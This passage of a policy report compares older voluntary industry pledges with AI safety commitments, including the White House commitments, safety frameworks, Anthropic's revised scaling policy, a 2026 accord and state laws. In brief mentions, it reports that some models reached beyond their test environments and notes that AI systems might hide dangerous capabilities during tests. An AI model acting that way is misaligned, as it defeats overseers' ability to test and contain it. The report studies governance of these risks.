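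Companies that sign under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, while those that sign without one may be more committed to begin with. Either way, the finding suggests that a threat can get a company to sign, but regular inspection does more to make it keep its pledge. Segerson and Miceli's model doesn't account for this because it assumes that companies keep the pledges they sign.

There is less evidence on what happens to pledges when government pressure weakens. Lorillard left the cigarette advertising code eight months after Congress barred the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. That fits the idea that companies keep pledges because of such pressure, although the commission's new policy on tar figures gave Lorillard a more immediate reason to leave. Membership of the UN's methane partnership kept growing after the American government retreated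 from its methane rules, probably because European buyers still cared about methane emissions.

### Which conclusions survive

Governments can threaten a law more convincingly when companies could easily comply with it, so credible threats tend to accompany pledges that are cheap to keep. American farmers, for example, stood to lose at most a few percent of their productivity by no longer using antibiotics to make animals grow faster. Some of the apparent success of these threats may therefore be due to low costs.

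Counting kept promises can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because a strong threat can get a company to promise more, and an ambitious promise is easier to miss. Dutch farmers missed their target of a 70% cut in antibiotic use but reduced it by more than half. A simple count would rank them below a company that kept a promise to do almost nothing.

The 15 cases are also less independent than they look. Philip Morris appears in at least two of them. Tyson, Chick-fil-A and McDonald's all bought or sold meat in the United States while the FDA was changing its policy, and the three European farming programmes developed under many of the same EU rules. That leaves perhaps half a dozen independent cases, too few to distinguish the effects of five features statistically.

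The best-supported conclusion is that a kept pledge may have changed nothing. Studies of the German cement industry and the Responsibility Deal both support this, using quite different methods. There is also good evidence that an industry code without outside checks or penalties does not make its members cut pollution faster than other firms, though most of that evidence comes from one industry in one country.

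The link between cost and outcome holds after some recoding of the table and has an obvious explanation, so it is probably real. The finding that verification fails to protect an expensive promise without a backstop is less certain, because it rests on a handful of companies. The effect of a backstop is the hardest to estimate. It added only a few percentage points in the energy programmes, but Danish pig farmers cut their antibiotic use by a quarter within two years of facing penalties. The Danish penalties may have worked so much better because they applied to individual farms whose antibiotic use the government could measure.

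### Pledges as drafts for law

A modest pledge can still be useful if compulsory rules are years away, as they were when the FDA asked drug companies to change their labels. Morgenstern and Pizer recommend voluntary programmes when a law would be premature, lacks political support or will take a long time to pass. They expect the largest gains in areas that companies have not yet examined closely, as was the case with toxic chemicals around 1990.

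A pledge can take effect sooner than a law, but this helps little if the pledge also delays the law. Suppose a law would cut emissions by 30% but take five years to pass. A pledge that cuts them by 5% in the meantime avoids emissions equal to a quarter of one year's total. If the pledge delays the law by one year, the extra emissions in that year cancel out the whole saving. Pledges can also last much longer than the five years in this example, as Britain's tobacco agreements did, at 31 years.

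Regulators can also learn from pledges what to require. A company that tries to measure its methane emissions finds out which instruments work and what they cost, and a regulator can then write a rule that engineers know how to follow. The EU based its methane regulation on the reporting system that oil companies had joined voluntarily. When the Danish government banned growth promoters, it knew that the industry could manage without them because farmers had already stopped using them.

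Pledges work best when they produce data that outsiders can use. Salt targets and farm antibiotic records produced such data, whereas most Responsibility Deal pledges produced only reports of activities. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014) warns regulators of the "severe limits" of recognition schemes such as the EPA's Performance Track, but says other kinds of voluntary programme may be useful.

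Companies know their pledges may become law, and some write them with that in mind, as oil executives did with methane. But lawmakers don't have to adopt a pledge as written. California's governor, for example, vetoed a bill modelled on the FDA's voluntary antibiotic policy before signing a stricter one.

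## AI safety commitments compared with this record

California has turned one kind of AI pledge into law. The state requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily published the first such framework in September 2023. Most other AI commitments are still not required by law.

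### What the companies have promised

| Commitment | Who made it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight promises, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and hold back any model whose risks the company can't keep below a limit it has set |
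| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | 12 companies by 2025 | Thresholds and safeguards that each company chooses for itself |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No signatories | Ten general principles, such as keeping humans in control |

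Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The 2023 commitments left out many models. At first they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released, so they would never have applied to a company that stayed just behind the leader. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House extended them to any model more powerful than the company's own best existing one.

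Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the 2026 accord's wording on hacking to earlier incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. In a poll conducted the month of the accord, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

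The six companies in the accord later agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming their internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

King Charles unveiled the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, after confidential talks that included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The principles state that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). They are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026), and they have no enforcement mechanism (Faisal, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, 2026). Because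 they also have no signatories and no measurable terms, nobody can show that a company has broken them.

### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues tested whether companies had kept their White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes.

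The average score was 53%, though the abstract of the published version gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Three questions covered this promise, so the other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must together have earned about 8 of their 15 possible points.

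The 17% measures disclosure more than security, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. But almost 18 months after the first companies signed, the public still couldn't tell which of them had protected their weights as promised.

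The scores may be too generous in other respects, because they are based on companies' descriptions of themselves. They also don't show what the commitments changed. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and may have been doing much of this work before they made the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment within six months, partly to show what it led them to do differently. Evaluators of England's Responsibility Deal had at least some information of that kind from the plans its signatories filed.

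### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one, so at least four of the 16 original signatories had missed the deadline.

The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria set a demanding standard for an industry that has been managing these risks for only a few years. Still, a company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting what their rivals already have.

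The frameworks are weakest where they would restrict a company most. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable test. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Börkey and Lévêque found similar gaps in the typical industry code of the 1990s.

Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that seemed to weaken from one version to the next without a clear explanation. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened pledge.

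These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, assesses more than frameworks in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI describes the index as having 33 indicators in six areas of safety practice. A broad index can show that a company has a good policy but poor conduct, although its overall grade depends more on how the graders weigh different kinds of evidence.

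### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and deployment.

From the start, the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception, which was in a footnote, made all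 the commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's framework.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The company promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did. But it turned stronger security, designed to stop governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

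Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Later thresholds might also require some security measures that no single company could provide. RAND, a research institute, describes the highest level in its security standard as "currently not possible".

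Anthropic also argued that if it paused and others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument is hard to dismiss but also convenient, because every developer in a race can believe it is the responsible one.

The change fits the pattern among the 15 older pledges, in which companies mostly kept cheap promises and retreated from expensive ones. Anthropic kept safeguards it could sustain and withdrew a promise that might have made it fall behind the leading developers.

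Some critics complained that Anthropic had made the original promise sound more binding than it was. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. At first they disliked the new version and feared that it would make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and would encourage other companies to weaken their own promises.

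Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause after considering the alternatives. The company could have kept the promise and paused, or kept it and used the exception. Using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that the company wouldn't follow. They also said that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

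In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. Each year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. But Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances.

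The new policy also changed Anthropic's default safeguards for future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies may lead to the same result when the facts about competitors are known, but when they are uncertain, Anthropic would now go ahead with the weaker safeguards instead of keeping the stronger ones.

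In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold covers AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.0 of the policy commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap once it passes this threshold. An earlier version would have required it to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level well before that point.

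In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, publicly corrected the company's August Risk Report, saying that it had understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR also reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's conclusion for themselves.

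### When a safeguard depends on rivals

Anthropic's old exception was a competitor clause, a term that makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, safeguards could also depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

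Such clauses are reasonable for each company but dangerous for everyone. Suppose two developers have each built a model that could help someone make a weapon. If one releases its model, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. If both do, it is 1.1%, because most people who want such help need only one model.

Each developer would hold its model back if it thought that doing so would prevent the full 1% risk to the public. But each expects the other to release, so it counts only the extra 0.1 percentage points as its own contribution and releases its model too. Although each is right about the effect of its own choice, together they create a 1.1% risk that both would have rejected.

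Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the whole industry. A release by the least careful developer can trigger the clauses in all the others' commitments, even if that developer has made no promise itself.

A clause like OpenAI's is still better than an unconditional promise that a company secretly expects to break, because others can see in advance what might end the commitment. The clause would be more useful if someone other than the company decided whether the condition had been met. The drug companies' promise to invest in antibiotics also depended on a condition that no outside party was assigned to judge.

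A clause about competitors can also strengthen a pledge. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at comparable cost. This could spread good ideas quickly, but it does little for a safeguard so expensive that no company wants to adopt it first. The same problem emptied the banks' net-zero alliance after its large American members left.

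### A developer that slowed down anyway

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

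None of the 15 older pledges closely parallels Anthropic's case. Anthropic withdrew a promise and then accepted a disadvantage on its own, whereas BP, Chick-fil-A and McDonald's all retreated from promises they had made alone. Anthropic's decision shows that a company in a race can choose restraint without a law or an agreement with its rivals.

The effect on the race is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped training.

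The forecast of two or three days covers only one effect of the delay, which could matter more in other ways. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft, and one company's visible sacrifice might make it easier for another to make one too. But if the aim is to give society more time, one developer acting alone can't add much.

### What the accord and the state laws add

The table below compares AI commitments and laws on most of the features used for the older pledges. It leaves out cost, which for most of these commitments and laws will depend on how capable future models are.

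| Commitment or law | Clear measure and date | Verification | Backstop | Rivals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | No | Partly |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Partly | Partly | Partly, through state law | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Partly | Promised | No | Six companies |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
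| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Partly | No? | Yes | Large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partly | No? | Yes | Large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Partly | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | Large developers |

The accord's main contribution is the outside auditor. Tobacco companies planned independent audits for their 2001 marketing standards but dropped them before the launch, so the AI companies have already gone further by including audits in the signed text. The quality of the audits is less certain, because each company hires its own auditor, much as developers of carbon offsets choose the firms that verify their projects. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not require the company to publish the findings.

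The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors by the end of December but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but can't judge whether they are good enough without a common standard. If the companies influence that standard, they may make it easy to meet.

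The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. The signatories accepted that its terms might one day become law, and The Straits Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. But he also said that AI firms should police themselves. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies that believe him will see almost no chance of a federal law and accept only a pledge that costs them little. The accord also doesn't bind Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, so a signatory that slows down could still lose customers to them.

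State law provides some of the missing legal backing. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. California's law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York will require such reports within 72 hours from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue, so bad publicity or the loss of a large customer would probably hurt more. But a breach of the law also gives journalists, investors and other regulators a definite violation to cite, which they lacked when a company broke a voluntary promise.

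Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

California's approach resembles the FDA's policy on growth promotion, under which a company's voluntary label change became legally binding. But a drug label states what farmers may not do, while a safety framework often describes what a company "may consider". Developers can avoid fines by promising less, so a law that punishes broken promises may lead to vaguer ones. Regulators could prevent this by setting minimum terms, as the EU has begun to do.

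### Where the comparison breaks down

AI develops much faster than the harms that the earlier pledges addressed. Britain relied on voluntary tobacco agreements for 31 years, and a government that discovered its mistake could still prevent many later deaths. Anthropic found that more powerful models could be available by the time a laboratory study of one model's dangers finished. An annual audit might therefore describe models that a company has already replaced. Stelling and colleagues add that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from a failed pledge.

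The small number of leading AI developers could make cooperation easier. The White House got six signatures on one document, whereas Denmark had to influence thousands of pig farmers. America's nuclear operators were also few, and they managed to inspect one another. But AI developers compete much harder than those operators did, for the same customers, staff and investors, and each may believe that a short lead could become permanent.

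The harm from AI is also harder to measure. Danish officials could count the doses that each farm used, and a satellite can detect methane regardless of what the operator reports. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a model raises the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Some AI systems might also hide dangerous capabilities during a test, a problem that inspectors of farms and gas wells never faced.

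Regulators can still measure some of what companies do about the risk, such as how quickly they report incidents, whether their security withstands a simulated attack, and whether they ran the tests they promised before releasing a model. Promises about these actions are closer to the older pledges on climate, tobacco and antibiotics, and outsiders can see whether a company keeps them.
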